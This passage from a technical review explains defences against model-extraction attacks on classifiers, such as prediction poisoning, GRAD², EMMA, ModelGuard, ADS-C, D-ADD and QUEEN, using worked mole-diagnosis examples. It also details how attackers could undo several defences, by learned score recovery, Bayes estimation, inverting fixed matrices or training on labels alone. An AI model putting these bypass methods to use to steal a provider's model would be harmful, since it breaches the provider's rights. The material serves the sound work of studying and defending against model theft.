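Wang and colleagues propose that Caliber add noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged, so other customers would get unaltered answers. The table therefore shows what an honest customer would lose if the detector flagged them by mistake. Customers with difficult cases would lose the most, because the noise depends on the model's median gap rather than the gap for each input.

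The researchers also proved a limit on how cheaply an attacker can remove the noise. If the provider draws new noise for every query, $M$ repeats can reduce the noise level for an input from $v$ to no less than $v/M$ in the worst case. An attacker who can tolerate a level of $v_{\text{use}}$ therefore needs

$$M \ge \frac{v}{v_{\text{use}}}$$

queries per input. Getting from 0.58 to 0.036 takes about 16, as many as the attacker needed in the averaging experiment, and no other way of combining the answers can guarantee a better result.

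The proof covers only the recovery of scores for a single input. A copy also learns by comparing answers across thousands of different inputs, and Wang and colleagues say the minimum number of queries needed for extraction as a whole is unknown. The attackers in their experiments used inputs of the same kind as the target's training data, so the experiments don't show how well Caliber works against attackers who use unrelated or artificial inputs.

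### Confining errors to the decision boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, proposed flipping labels only near the decision boundary, where the halfway-point attack sends most of its queries. Their defence applies to models with two labels. For each query, the provider raises and lowers each feature in turn by a small amount $\Delta$ and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the query lies in the protected zone around the boundary. This takes two extra runs of the model per feature, so a model with 113 features needs 226 extra runs for each new query.

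Outside the zone, the provider returns the true label. Inside it, the provider keeps the true label with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise flips it. Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the perturbation budget, and a smaller value means more flips. At 0.64, the provider flips about 22% of labels in the zone. At 0.01, the main setting in the experiments, it flips about 46%, which is close to tossing a coin. It also stores each answer and returns the same one if the query comes again, so repeating a query doesn't help.

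Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL on models that predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether adults earned more than $50,000. The copies' agreement with the target on inputs in the zone fell by up to 12%. When overall agreement was the same, BDPL reduced agreement in the zone by 5–7% more than flipping labels everywhere did, but they reported this comparison for only one model.

More than 80% of answers stayed unchanged in three of the four tests, but the changed ones all go to people whose queries lie near the boundary. If 500 of 10,000 ordinary queries fell in the zone, the provider would flip about 230 labels. That would leave 97.7% of all answers unchanged but flip nearly half of the answers to those 500 queries. A poisonous mushroom that the model had correctly classified by a narrow margin could be reported as edible, and repeating the query would give the same answer.

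Zheng and colleagues claim that an attacker cannot locate the boundary more precisely than the zone allows, however many queries they send. Their experiments used an attacker who searched for the boundary in the usual way, but one who knew about the defence could look for the edges of the zone. If a model has one feature, a boundary at 0 and a $\Delta$ of 0.125, the labels are consistent below −0.125 and above 0.125 and mixed in between. The attacker could query many slightly different inputs to find where the mixing starts and stops, then take the midpoint as an estimate of the boundary.

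## Choosing the change that most harms a copy's training

Random noise harms a copy mainly by making every answer worse, and training averages out much of the noise. A provider can do more damage with a change of the same size by calculating which altered answer would most mislead a model that trains on it. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate this, and others have shown how an attacker could undo some of the resulting changes.

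### The reverse sigmoid

Lee and colleagues at IBM proposed an early method in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*. The provider passes each probability $y_j$ through a fixed formula:

$$\hat y_j = \alpha\Big(y_j - \beta\big(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\beta$ controls the size of the change, $\gamma$ controls its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The formula lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it.

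Suppose the model gives a plainly harmless mole probabilities of 0.99 for "harmless", 0.009 for "atypical" and 0.001 for "melanoma". With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the provider returns 0.66, 0.15 and 0.19. The label is still right, but "melanoma" now looks more likely than "atypical", and a copy trained on this answer learns the wrong order. A clinic that refers every patient with a melanoma probability above 0.05 would refer this one, although the model's original probability was 0.001.

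An attacker can't recover the true probabilities just by inverting the formula, because two different true probabilities can give the same result. With $K$ labels, the attacker may have to choose between up to $2^K$ combinations.

Lee and colleagues tested the defence on five image datasets and one dataset of film reviews, with 19,200 queries each. On CIFAR10, the target's accuracy fell from 75% to 73%, and the copy reached 36%. On CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the target stayed at 43% and the copy got 2%, barely better than guessing. On film reviews, which have two labels, the target stayed at 81% and the copy got 60%.

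The researchers tried to beat their own defence on CIFAR10. When they built the same formula into the copy, it agreed with the target on 10% of inputs. With a different loss function, agreement was 18%. They also trained a small neural network on 16,670 pairs of true and altered answers to recover the true probabilities, but agreement was only 22%. When they ignored the probabilities and trained the copy on the labels alone, agreement rose to 78%.

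The defence therefore only forces an informed attacker to work from labels. On CIFAR10, that took 19,200 queries instead of 4,800 with true probabilities. At $1 per thousand queries, the low end of the prices the researchers quote, the cost would rise from about $5 to $19. Their claim that an attacker may need up to 64 times as many queries comes from handwritten digits, where 300 images with probabilities gave 97% agreement and 19,200 images with labels gave 96%.

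### Prediction poisoning

The reverse sigmoid alters answers without estimating their effect on the copy's training. Prediction poisoning, a defence by Orekondy and colleagues, estimates this effect for each query and picks the answer that most misdirects the training.

A copy learns from an answer in a small step. The training algorithm works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the provider returns the probabilities $\tilde y$ and the copy gives label $k$ the probability $F_k(x;w)$, the usual loss for one query is

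$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \tilde y_k \log F_k(x;w)$$

so the step points along

$$a = -\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \sum_k \tilde y_k \nabla_w \log F_k(x;w) = G^\top \tilde y$$

Row $k$ of the matrix $G$ is the direction in which the parameters would move if the answer gave label $k$ a probability of 1. Any other answer moves them along an average of the rows, weighted by the answer's probabilities, which the provider controls.

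The true answer $y$ would produce the step $u = G^\top y$. The provider looks for the answer that turns the step furthest from $u$:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\| \frac{G^\top \tilde y}{\|G^\top \tilde y\|} - \frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|} \right\|^2 = \max_{\tilde y}\ 2(1-\cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two steps. The expression is 0 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite. The altered answer must satisfy

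$$\tilde y_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \tilde y_k = 1, \qquad \sum_k |\tilde y_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon$$

A stricter variant, MAD-argmax, adds the condition that the label with the highest probability must stay the same.

The earlier mole had probabilities of 0.66 for "harmless", 0.24 for "atypical" and 0.10 for "melanoma". Suppose the copy has only two parameters, and that training on a fully certain answer would move them along (1, 0) for "harmless", (−0.5, 0.87) for "atypical" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "melanoma". The true answer then gives a step of (0.49, 0.12). With a budget of 0.4, the provider might return (0.51, 0.19, 0.30), which gives a step of (0.27, −0.10), 34 degrees off the true direction. With a budget of 0.8, it might return (0.37, 0.13, 0.50), but MAD-argmax would not allow this because it changes the label to melanoma.

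The objective is hard to maximise exactly, so Orekondy and colleagues use a shortcut. They find the single label that, if returned with complete certainty, would turn the step furthest, then move the true answer towards that label until it reaches the limit on how much it may change. For the mole, that label is melanoma. The shortcut can miss the best change. Here, shifting the same 0.4 to "atypical" would have turned the step further, by 40 degrees.

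The provider doesn't have the attacker's copy, so it calculates $G$ from a stand-in model. An untrained stand-in with random parameters worked best, perhaps because a model that is still badly wrong gives clearer gradients. The defence handles each query separately and in the same way, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts.

### What the "85 times" claim means

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four attacks, each with 50,000 queries. Without a defence, the strongest attack, Knockoff Nets, produced copies with accuracies from 51.9% on CIFAR100 to 99.1% on handwritten digits. The defence reduced the copies' accuracy by 30–53% on digits and 13–28% on bird species, and lowered the target's own accuracy by 1–2%. *Black-Box Dissector* also measured the users' loss on CIFAR10, where prediction poisoning left the target's accuracy at 91.56%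 in one setting and lowered it to 89.45% in another.

The defence also multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85, according to the paper's abstract. Because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the original rate must have been below 1.2%. Among the reported copies, only the Knockoff copy of the digit classifier had a rate that low, at 0.9%, and 85 times that is about 77%. If the reductions at a 1–2% loss are in percentage points, this copy's error rate at that loss would be at most 54%, or 60 times the original. The factor of 85 probably comes from a setting that alters answers more.

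A large multiple of the error rate is also easier to reach on an easy task, where the rate starts low. The undefended copy of the bird classifier was wrong 34.9% of the time, so even being wrong every time would have less than tripled its error rate. The reported reductions in accuracy on birds would raise the error rate to between 48% and 63%, which is less than double. That increase may still matter more to a provider than the result on digits, because anyone can learn to classify digits from free public data.

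### Gradient redirection

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replaced the search for the largest angle with a simpler problem. The provider chooses a direction $z$ in which to push the copy's parameters, and then looks for the answer that pushes hardest:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle G^\top \tilde y,\ z\rangle$$

The constraints on the probabilities and the budget are as before. Because $\langle G^\top \tilde y, z\rangle = \tilde y^\top (Gz)$, each label has a fixed score, its entry in $Gz$, and the provider needs to shift probability from low-scoring labels to the highest-scoring one. It sorts the labels by score, adds up to $\varepsilon/2$ to the highest, and takes the same amount from the lowest, moving on to the next lowest if that label has no probability left. Mazeika and colleagues proved that this method always finds the best answer for the stand-in and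 the chosen direction.

For the mole, suppose the provider pushes directly against the true step, so $z = (-0.49, -0.12)$. The scores are −0.49 for "harmless", 0.14 for "atypical" and 0.35 for "melanoma". With a budget of 0.4, the provider moves 0.2 from "harmless" to "melanoma" and returns (0.46, 0.24, 0.30). The step shrinks from (0.49, 0.12) to (0.19, −0.05), so the copy learns much less from the answer.

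Prediction poisoning has to compute all of $G$, which takes a separate backward pass through the stand-in for every label. That would be very slow for a model with tens of thousands of labels. Gradient redirection has to compute only the product $Gz$, which takes about as much computation as three extra runs of the stand-in, regardless of the number of labels.

If the provider alters each answer to oppose that query's true training step, the effects of different queries can cancel out. The full defence, GRAD², uses the same direction for every query, a vector of ones meant to increase all the copy's parameters together. It also uses a stand-in trained briefly on the attacker's queries. In the experiments, the attacker sent all its queries in one batch, so the provider had them before answering. A live service would have to keep retraining its stand-in on whatever queries arrived, without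 knowing which came from an attacker.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the defences at the same average change to the scores. Their attackers used ImageNet pictures of similar subjects to send 183,763 queries to the CIFAR10 model, 161,653 to the CIFAR100 model and 30,000 to the bird classifier. Without a defence, the copies were 91.0%, 64.5% and 59.7% accurate, respectively.

| Target | Average summed change | Copy accuracy, reverse sigmoid | Copy accuracy, prediction poisoning | Copy accuracy, GRAD² |
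|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.1 | 91.0% | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.2 | 90.9% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.5 | 90.7% | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR100 | 0.1 | 63.7% | 64.1% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR100 | 0.2 | 63.2% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR100 | 0.5 | 62.0% | 57.4% | 55.9% |
| Birds | 0.1 | 58.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Birds | 0.2 | 57.4% | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Birds | 0.5 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

At an average change of 0.1, none of the defences lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 1.5 points. At 0.2, the largest fall was 4.3 points. A provider that wants to change its scores only slightly therefore gets very little protection from any of them. At 0.5, the best defence lowered the copy's accuracy by 6.5 to 15.3 points, but a change of that size could lower a user's top score from 0.70 to 0.45.

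The defences look better when researchers count only wrong labels as a loss. When the target's accuracy fell by one percentage point, GRAD² lowered copy accuracy to 83.6% on CIFAR10, 56.6% on CIFAR100 and 45.9% on birds. Prediction poisoning lowered it to 87.4%, 57.0% and 50.4% respectively.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a copy on only the top labels instead of the altered scores. Against a weak defence it did worse than a copy trained on the scores, but it lost less accuracy as the defence got stronger. An attacker can train both and keep whichever does better on its own labelled examples.

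The provider can choose any direction, so it can also try to teach the copy something specific. In one experiment, the researchers successfully steered a copy towards giving a chosen label to a secret image, which could later help identify the copy as stolen. However, they had full access to the copy's parameters throughout its training, which a real provider would not have.

### One matrix for every answer

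Wu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, avoid calculating a new change for each query. Their defence, EMMA, does the hard work once and produces a table of numbers $T$ with one row and one column per label. The provider then multiplies every answer by it:

$$\tilde y = y\,T$$

Each row of $T$ sums to one and gives the share of a label's probability that goes to every label. Suppose the mole classifier uses

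$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.5 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The answer (0.66, 0.24, 0.10) becomes (0.478, 0.226, 0.296). "Harmless" still has the highest probability, because the change leaves more of each label's probability in place than it moves to any other label. When the highest probabilities in an answer are closer together, the change can still alter which label is most probable.

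To find a good matrix, Wu and colleagues simulate an attack. A stand-in takes one training step on the altered answers, and the researchers then adjust the matrix to reduce

$$\lambda \cdot \big(-\log \tilde y_k\big) + (1-\lambda)\cdot\big(-\log(1-g_k)\big)$$

averaged over the queries, where $k$ is the target's original label and $g_k$ is the probability the stand-in gives it after the step. The first term rewards altered answers that keep the original label likely, and the second rewards a stand-in that has learned to reject it. The stand-in then takes a real step with the new matrix, and the two continue in turn. The setting $\lambda$ decides how far to favour users over harm to the copy.

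The table shows copy accuracy when each defence lowers the target's accuracy by one percentage point. "Unrelated" attackers sent pictures from a different dataset, such as CIFAR100 pictures to a CIFAR10 model, and "related" attackers used the same ImageNet collections as in the GRAD² tests.

| Target and queries | No defence | Prediction poisoning | GRAD² | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, unrelated | 85.2% | 80.6% | 77.4% | 61.8% |
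| CIFAR10, related | 91.8% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR100, unrelated | 52.0% | 36.6% | 41.2% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR100, related | 66.8% | 58.7% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Birds, unrelated | 48.9% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 19.1% |
| Birds, related | 62.1% | 51.0% | 50.3% | 36.4% |

EMMA did best in every row, but its effect depended heavily on the attacker's pictures. It lowered the CIFAR10 copy's accuracy by 23 points when the queries were unrelated pictures and by fewer than 8 when they were related. A competitor in the same business is likely to have related pictures.

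Much of the harm to the copy comes from optimising the noise. With unrelated queries to the CIFAR10 model, a copy was 71.4% accurate when the researchers spread the noise evenly over the other labels, and 32.4% accurate when they added the same amount using the optimised matrix. The optimised matrix was slightly worse for users, as the target's accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 94.8% with the even noise.

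The comparison counts only changes of label as a loss to users, but EMMA can also change the scores drastically. In one CIFAR10 test, the matrix moved about 77% of each label's probability to other labels while lowering the target's accuracy by only 2.35 points. If the target were certain of an answer, the returned probability for that answer would be about 0.23 on average, and the changes across all labels would add up to about 1.5 out of a possible 2. Mazeika and colleagues excluded results with an average change above 1.0 from their comparison because such scores would be of little use.

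A fixed matrix is also easy to work out by querying the model. When the target gives one label a probability of 1, it returns that label's row of $T$, so an obvious melanoma would come back as (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). An attacker could send one unmistakable example of each category, record the rows, and multiply later answers by the inverse matrix to recover the true scores.

A provider can also avoid extra work on each query by training the deception into the target. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) adds a simulated copy to the target's training and adjusts the target so that its answers would send the copy's gradients in the wrong direction. A provider with a finished model would have to train it again to use this method.

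### How an attacker recovers the true scores

An attacker who suspects a particular defence can learn to undo it. The attacker trains a model of its own, collects that model's true scores, and applies the suspected defence to them. This gives it as many pairs of altered and true scores as it wants, which it can use to train a second model to recover the true scores from the altered ones. The attacker then passes the provider's answers through this second model before training the copy. D-DAE, an attack that Chen, Guan and colleagues published in 2023, uses this kind of learned recovery. According to *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), D-DAE can invert defences that apply a fixed function to the scores.

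Tang and colleagues went further and asked what the best possible recovery would be. In their Bayes Attack, the attacker lists the true answers that could have produced the one it received and takes their average:

$$\tilde Y^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid \hat Y\,\big]$$

Here $Y$ stands for the true scores and $\hat Y$ for the scores the provider returned. No other estimate has a smaller expected squared error.

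They tested the attack on two versions of their own defence, ModelGuard. The simpler one, ModelGuard-W, solves

$$\min_{\hat y}\ \sum_k \hat y_k \log y_k$$

within the budget and without changing the top label. In practice it takes probability from the likeliest label and gives it to the least likely. For the mole, a budget of 0.4 gives (0.46, 0.24, 0.30), the same answer as gradient redirection gave, but without a stand-in.

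An attacker who knows the rule can work backwards from that answer. "Harmless" must have lost 0.2, so its true probability was 0.66, and one of the other labels must have gained 0.2. If "melanoma" gained it, the true answer was (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). If "atypical" did, the true answer was (0.66, 0.04, 0.30). If both are equally plausible, the attacker uses their average, (0.66, 0.14, 0.20). This estimate has a squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the returned answer.

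This is why ModelGuard-W protected the object classifier well against an attacker who trained on the altered scores but did little against one who first estimated the true scores.

A model with hundreds of labels has too many possible answers to list, so Tang and colleagues searched only among answers close to the true one. A real attacker wouldn't know where to look, so their attack is probably stronger than one a provider would face. They also allowed the attacker unlimited queries, and left random defences out of the analysis because repeated queries could average the randomness away.

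### ModelGuard-S

ModelGuard-S, the stronger version, tries to make recovery impossible even for an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. It returns the same scores for a group of different true answers, so the attacker can't tell which of them the target actually gave. Tang and colleagues proved a minimum for the error that remains after any recovery method:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde Y - Y\|^2\big] \ \ge\ \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y \mid \hat Y)\right)$$

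Here $\tilde Y$ is the attacker's estimate, $N$ is the number of queries and $C$ is the number of labels. The last term, $h(Y \mid \hat Y)$, is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the true scores remain once the attacker has seen the returned ones. The defence tries to make this entropy as large as possible within the budget.

If the true scores behind each answer were spread evenly and independently over ranges of width $w$, the minimum error would be $NCw^2/17.1$, so doubling the width would quadruple it. Wider groups also give users coarser scores, and the budget limits their width.

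In the bird classifier test, the best copy made against ModelGuard-S was only about two points more accurate than one made from labels alone, so the defence removes most of the advantage that scores give an attacker, even one who tries to recover the original scores. But the bound doesn't cover labels, which the attacker still receives unaltered.

### ADS-C

Ullah and Khojasteh published ADS-C in July 2026. It adapts antidistillation sampling, a defence for language models, to classifiers. ADS-C uses a hidden model to recalculate the change to the output for every query, instead of applying a fixed formula.

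The provider trains a small stand-in and measures how far its answers differ from the target's on a private set of examples. It then makes two variants by moving the parameters a tiny distance $\eta$ along the gradient of this loss $g$: $\theta_+ = \theta + \eta g$, which is slightly worse than the stand-in, and $\theta_- = \theta - \eta g$, which is slightly better. For each query and label, the provider compares the two:

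$$\Delta(k \mid x) = \frac{\log p(k\mid x;\theta_+) - \log p(k\mid x;\theta_-)}{2\eta}$$

If the worse variant finds a label more likely than the better one does, training on that label should push a copy towards the worse variant. The provider therefore raises that label's score:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + \lambda\,\Delta\big)$$

The softmax turns logits into probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Each query needs two extra runs of small models but no gradient calculation, and the target needs no retraining.

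The method worked badly when used directly on classifiers. By Ullah and Khojasteh's standard, a defence that takes one point from the copy for each point it takes from users is no better than selling a worse model. At a strength of 0.5, the CIFAR100 copy lost 5.9 points while the target lost 12.2, and the CIFAR10 copy lost 9.6 while the target lost 11.3. At strengths below about 0.2, neither the copy nor the target changed by more than 1–2 points.

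They trace the problem to the gap between the target model's top two logits. On CIFAR100 the median gap was 5.5, far too large for a moderate change to matter, but 13.4% of inputs had gaps below 1. Applying the same strength of change to every query did almost nothing to the confident answers but changed the labels of the uncertain ones.

ADS-C sets the strength separately for each input, at the largest value that is sure to keep the top label. For label $t$ to stay ahead of label $j$, the provider needs

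$$\lambda\,\big(\Delta_j - \Delta_t\big) < \log p_t - \log p_j$$

Suppose the mole's $\Delta$ values are −1 for "harmless", 1 for "atypical" and 4 for "melanoma". The logits were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, so "harmless" leads "atypical" by 1.0 and "melanoma" by 1.9. It stays ahead of "atypical" at strengths below 0.5 and ahead of "melanoma" at strengths below 0.38. At a strength of 0.35, the provider would return probabilities of 0.38 for "harmless" and 0.33 for "melanoma".

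With this rule, copies lost 17.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR100, 29.6 on CIFAR10 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 categories. The unmodified method would have had to lower the target's own accuracy by 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points to do the same damage. Ullah and Khojasteh say ADS-C does no harm at all to users, because every top label stays the same. In the mole example, though, the probability of melanoma rose from 0.10 to 0.33, which would mislead anyone who relies on that figure.

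An attacker can also avoid nearly all the damage by ignoring the scores and training on labels alone. On the two CIFAR datasets, copies trained this way were 17.1 and 29.7 points more accurate than copies trained on the altered scores. That would put them within about half a point of copies trained on the true scores. The attackers in these tests had queries from the same source as the target's training data, which makes labels especially useful. An attacker with fewer or less suitable pictures would lose more accuracy without the true scores.

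The researchers tried relaxing the guarantee so that an attacker couldn't trust every label. In one version the provider applies the limit only some of the time, and in the other it applies a minimum strength even to doubtful answers. Both versions give some wrong labels to ordinary users as well as attackers.

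## Giving altered answers only to suspicious queries

The defences that did best in the GRAD² and EMMA tests change answers for everyone, so ordinary users always get worse answers. A provider can spare most of them by altering answers only when a query or an account looks like part of an attack. It can then make much larger changes, but a customer it mistakenly suspects may get a wrong answer.

### Adaptive misinformation

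Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed an early version of this idea in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2020). They noticed that attackers who lack the target's training data send out-of-distribution queries, and that a classifier is usually less confident about these than about the inputs it was built for. Their defence therefore treats a low top probability, $m$, as a sign of an attack.

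The provider trains a second, misleading model to give the correct label as little probability as possible. It then mixes the true answer $y$ with the misleading one $\hat y$:

$$\tilde y = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,\hat y \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(m-\tau)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the top probability below which a query looks suspicious, and $\nu$ controls how abruptly the answer changes near $\tau$. With $\nu = 20$ and $\tau = 0.7$, $\alpha$ is about 0.02 when the top probability is 0.9 and about 0.98 when it is 0.5. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, so almost every answer was either the true one or the misleading one.

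The mole with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 is an ordinary query, but its top probability is slightly below 0.7, so with $\nu = 20$, α is 0.69. If the misleading model outputs (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), the provider returns (0.24, 0.18, 0.58), and the dermatologist reads "melanoma". A low top probability can mean that a picture is unfamiliar or just that it is difficult, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

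To make unfamiliar images easier to spot, Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the target to give every label the same probability on a set of unrelated images. The provider can catch more attack queries by raising $\tau$, but this also misleads more ordinary users.

By the paper's own summary, adaptive misinformation lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by up to 40% and accuracy for users by less than 0.5%. In the most striking comparison, on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning, but both defences had by then lowered user accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. The advantage over prediction poisoning was much smaller against an attacker who started with 150 genuine images and generated variations of them. When that attacker trained on labels alone, adaptive misinformation did about as well as prediction poisoning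 or slightly better.

The researchers then removed the adaptive step and mixed the same share of misinformation into every answer from a handwritten-digit classifier. Accuracy for users fell steeply, but the copy stayed accurate because the altered answers still resembled the true ones. They also found that much of the protection came from training the target on unrelated images. Without any misinformation, a copy of a clothing classifier was 39.5% accurate if the target had received this training and 65.9% if it had not.

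Attackers who generate their own pictures are harder to stop this way. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, tested adaptive misinformation against DFME, an attack that needs no real images. The copied model's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 88.1% to 82.0%, and accuracy for users fell by 0.9 points. One likely reason is that a generator can produce pictures that the target classifies confidently, and the defence answers these truthfully.

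An attacker can also keep only the confident answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that this would take far more queries, and that the provider could hide the difference between true and misleading answers by making the true ones less confident or the misleading ones more confident. Making true answers less confident would give every user less useful information. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that their defence is already unsuitable for customers who rely on confidence scores.

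### Scoring an account's recent queries

A single image is weak evidence of an attack, since a customer's blurred photograph may look stranger than an attacker's carefully chosen one. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, therefore look at many queries from the same account. Their defence, D-ADD, stores the features of each account's last 64 queries, or 256 for a model with 100 categories. Features are numbers the target model computes from an image before choosing a label.

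For each predicted label $c$, the provider compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the account's features ($a$) with those of the training data ($r$):

$$d_c = \|\mu_c^r-\mu_c^a\|^2 + \text{tr}\Big[\Sigma_c^r+\Sigma_c^a-2\,(\Sigma_c^r\Sigma_c^a)^{1/2}\Big]$$

It then averages these distances, giving more weight to labels that appear more often among the account's queries. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose harmless moles in the training data have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on that feature. A dermatologist's harmless moles might have a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which gives a distance of 0.05. An attacker's pictures of dogs and lorries that the target labelled "harmless" might have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, which gives a distance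 of 5.

If the score is too high, the provider returns a random label. Against Knockoff Nets, this reduced the copy's accuracy from 87.1% to 10.3% on CIFAR10, which is no better than guessing, and from 49.3% to 5.2% on CIFAR100. Against an attack that uses only labels, the CIFAR10 copy's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy for ordinary users stayed at 94.27% on CIFAR10 and fell by 0.09 points on CIFAR100.

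The users in that test sent images from the same source as the training data. Mei and colleagues also tested the detector with ordinary users whose images came from other sources. When they set it to accept 95% of ordinary queries, it missed 1–2% of attack queries to the CIFAR10 model and 8–14% of those to a handwritten-digit model. The other 5% of ordinary queries would get random labels.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *QUEEN*, measure how much of each category an account has explored. They reduce each image's features to a point on a plane and draw a circle around the centre of every category, with a radius equal to the average distance $\bar d$ of the training images from that centre. A query at distance $d$ gets the score

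$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erfc}\!\left(\frac{d-\bar d}{\bar d}\right)$$

where erfc is a standard function that falls smoothly as its input grows. The score is 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at the edge. The provider treats each query inside the circle as a small disc of radius $r$, ignores any that overlap earlier ones, and adds up the account's coverage of the category:

$$C = \frac{r^2}{\bar d^{\,2}}\sum_i s_i^2$$

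If $r$ is a tenth of $\bar d$, a query at the centre adds 0.0085 and one at the edge adds 0.0025. Once the total passes a limit, the provider tries to reverse the copy's learning. It estimates the copy's answer $h$ by averaging the answers of several of its own models, and aims to return $2h - y$ instead of the true answer $y$. The copy's training step depends on the difference between its own answer and the one it receives, and since $h-(2h-y) = -(h-y)$, the altered answer reverses the direction of that step.

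For the mole, if the provider estimates the copy's answer as (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), it returns (0.34, 0.36, 0.30). This changes the label from "harmless" to "atypical", which would also mislead an honest user. When the formula gives negative probabilities, the provider returns the valid answer closest to it in direction.

QUEEN also alters the scores for every query outside the circles but keeps the labels. Because the radius is only the average distance, this may affect many ordinary users. If the points in a category form a round, normally distributed cloud, about 46% lie outside the circle. Chen and colleagues report that QUEEN protects models better than earlier defences with a relatively small loss of accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure these changes to the scores. A busy hospital that sends many different images could also reach the coverage limit through honest use.

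### Detecting generated pictures and unfamiliar graphs

Model-Guardian, the defence by Yang and colleagues, checks whether each query is a computer-generated image. It calculates how a pretrained network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, because generated images leave recognisable traces in the pattern of these changes. Three detectors examine the pattern, and the provider treats the query as malicious if any of them flags it.

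A flagged query gets milder treatment than under D-ADD. The provider adds the same number $r$ to all $K$ probabilities and rescales them:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i + r}{1 + Kr}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the mole's probabilities become 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24, so the labels stay in the same order. When an account reaches 50,000 queries, the provider cuts it off if more than half of those queries were flagged.

Yang and colleagues tried seven attacks on a CIFAR10 classifier. The copies were 35.2% to 94.0% accurate without the defence and 10.6% to 14.9% accurate with it, while accuracy for users stayed at 95.54%. The cut-off provided most of the protection. The copy from the DFME attack was 53.5% accurate with the altered scores alone, but 15.2% accurate with the detector and cut-off and no altered scores. Attackers cut off at 50,000 queries had used only 0.25% of their 20 million query budget.

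An attacker can easily undo the change to the scores. If the target assigns one label a probability of 1, the answer (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), from which the attacker can work out $r$ and then recover any true probability as $p_i = p'_i(1+Kr) - r$. Honest customers who use the altered scores as given are worse off. With three labels, no probability can fall below 0.2, so a clinic that refers patients whose probability is above 0.05 would refer every patient whose image the provider flagged.

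On average, the detector flagged about 4% of individual real images. A customer who sends generated images for a legitimate reason, such as checking artwork, would look like an attacker all the time.

Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, protect graph neural networks, which classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules. In a molecule's graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Model reprogramming changes what a finished model does by adding learned numbers to its inputs or internal values, without changing its parameters.

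Their defence, GraphRP, summarises each graph's structure, including how many connections its nodes have and how often their neighbours are connected to each other. It measures the distance $d$ from this summary to the nearest of five typical structures in the training data, and then alters the internal values $H$ in each layer of the model:

$$\tilde H = H + \alpha\lambda\tanh(\delta) \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-\tau)}}$$

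A familiar graph has an α near 0, so it gets almost the normal answer. The provider trains $\delta$ to keep answers to ordinary graphs correct and to move answers to unrelated graphs away from the true ones. The setting $\lambda$ limits the size of the change.

On MUTAG, a small set of molecules, GraphRP lowered the accuracy of one type of copy from 76.5% to 60.3%, and accuracy for users fell from 94.5% to 93.2%. On NCI1, a larger set, the copy's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 52.1% and accuracy for users fell from 84.5% to 81.6%. Wen and colleagues claim a loss of less than 2% for users, but the loss on NCI1 is about three points. GraphRP increased response time by about 8%.

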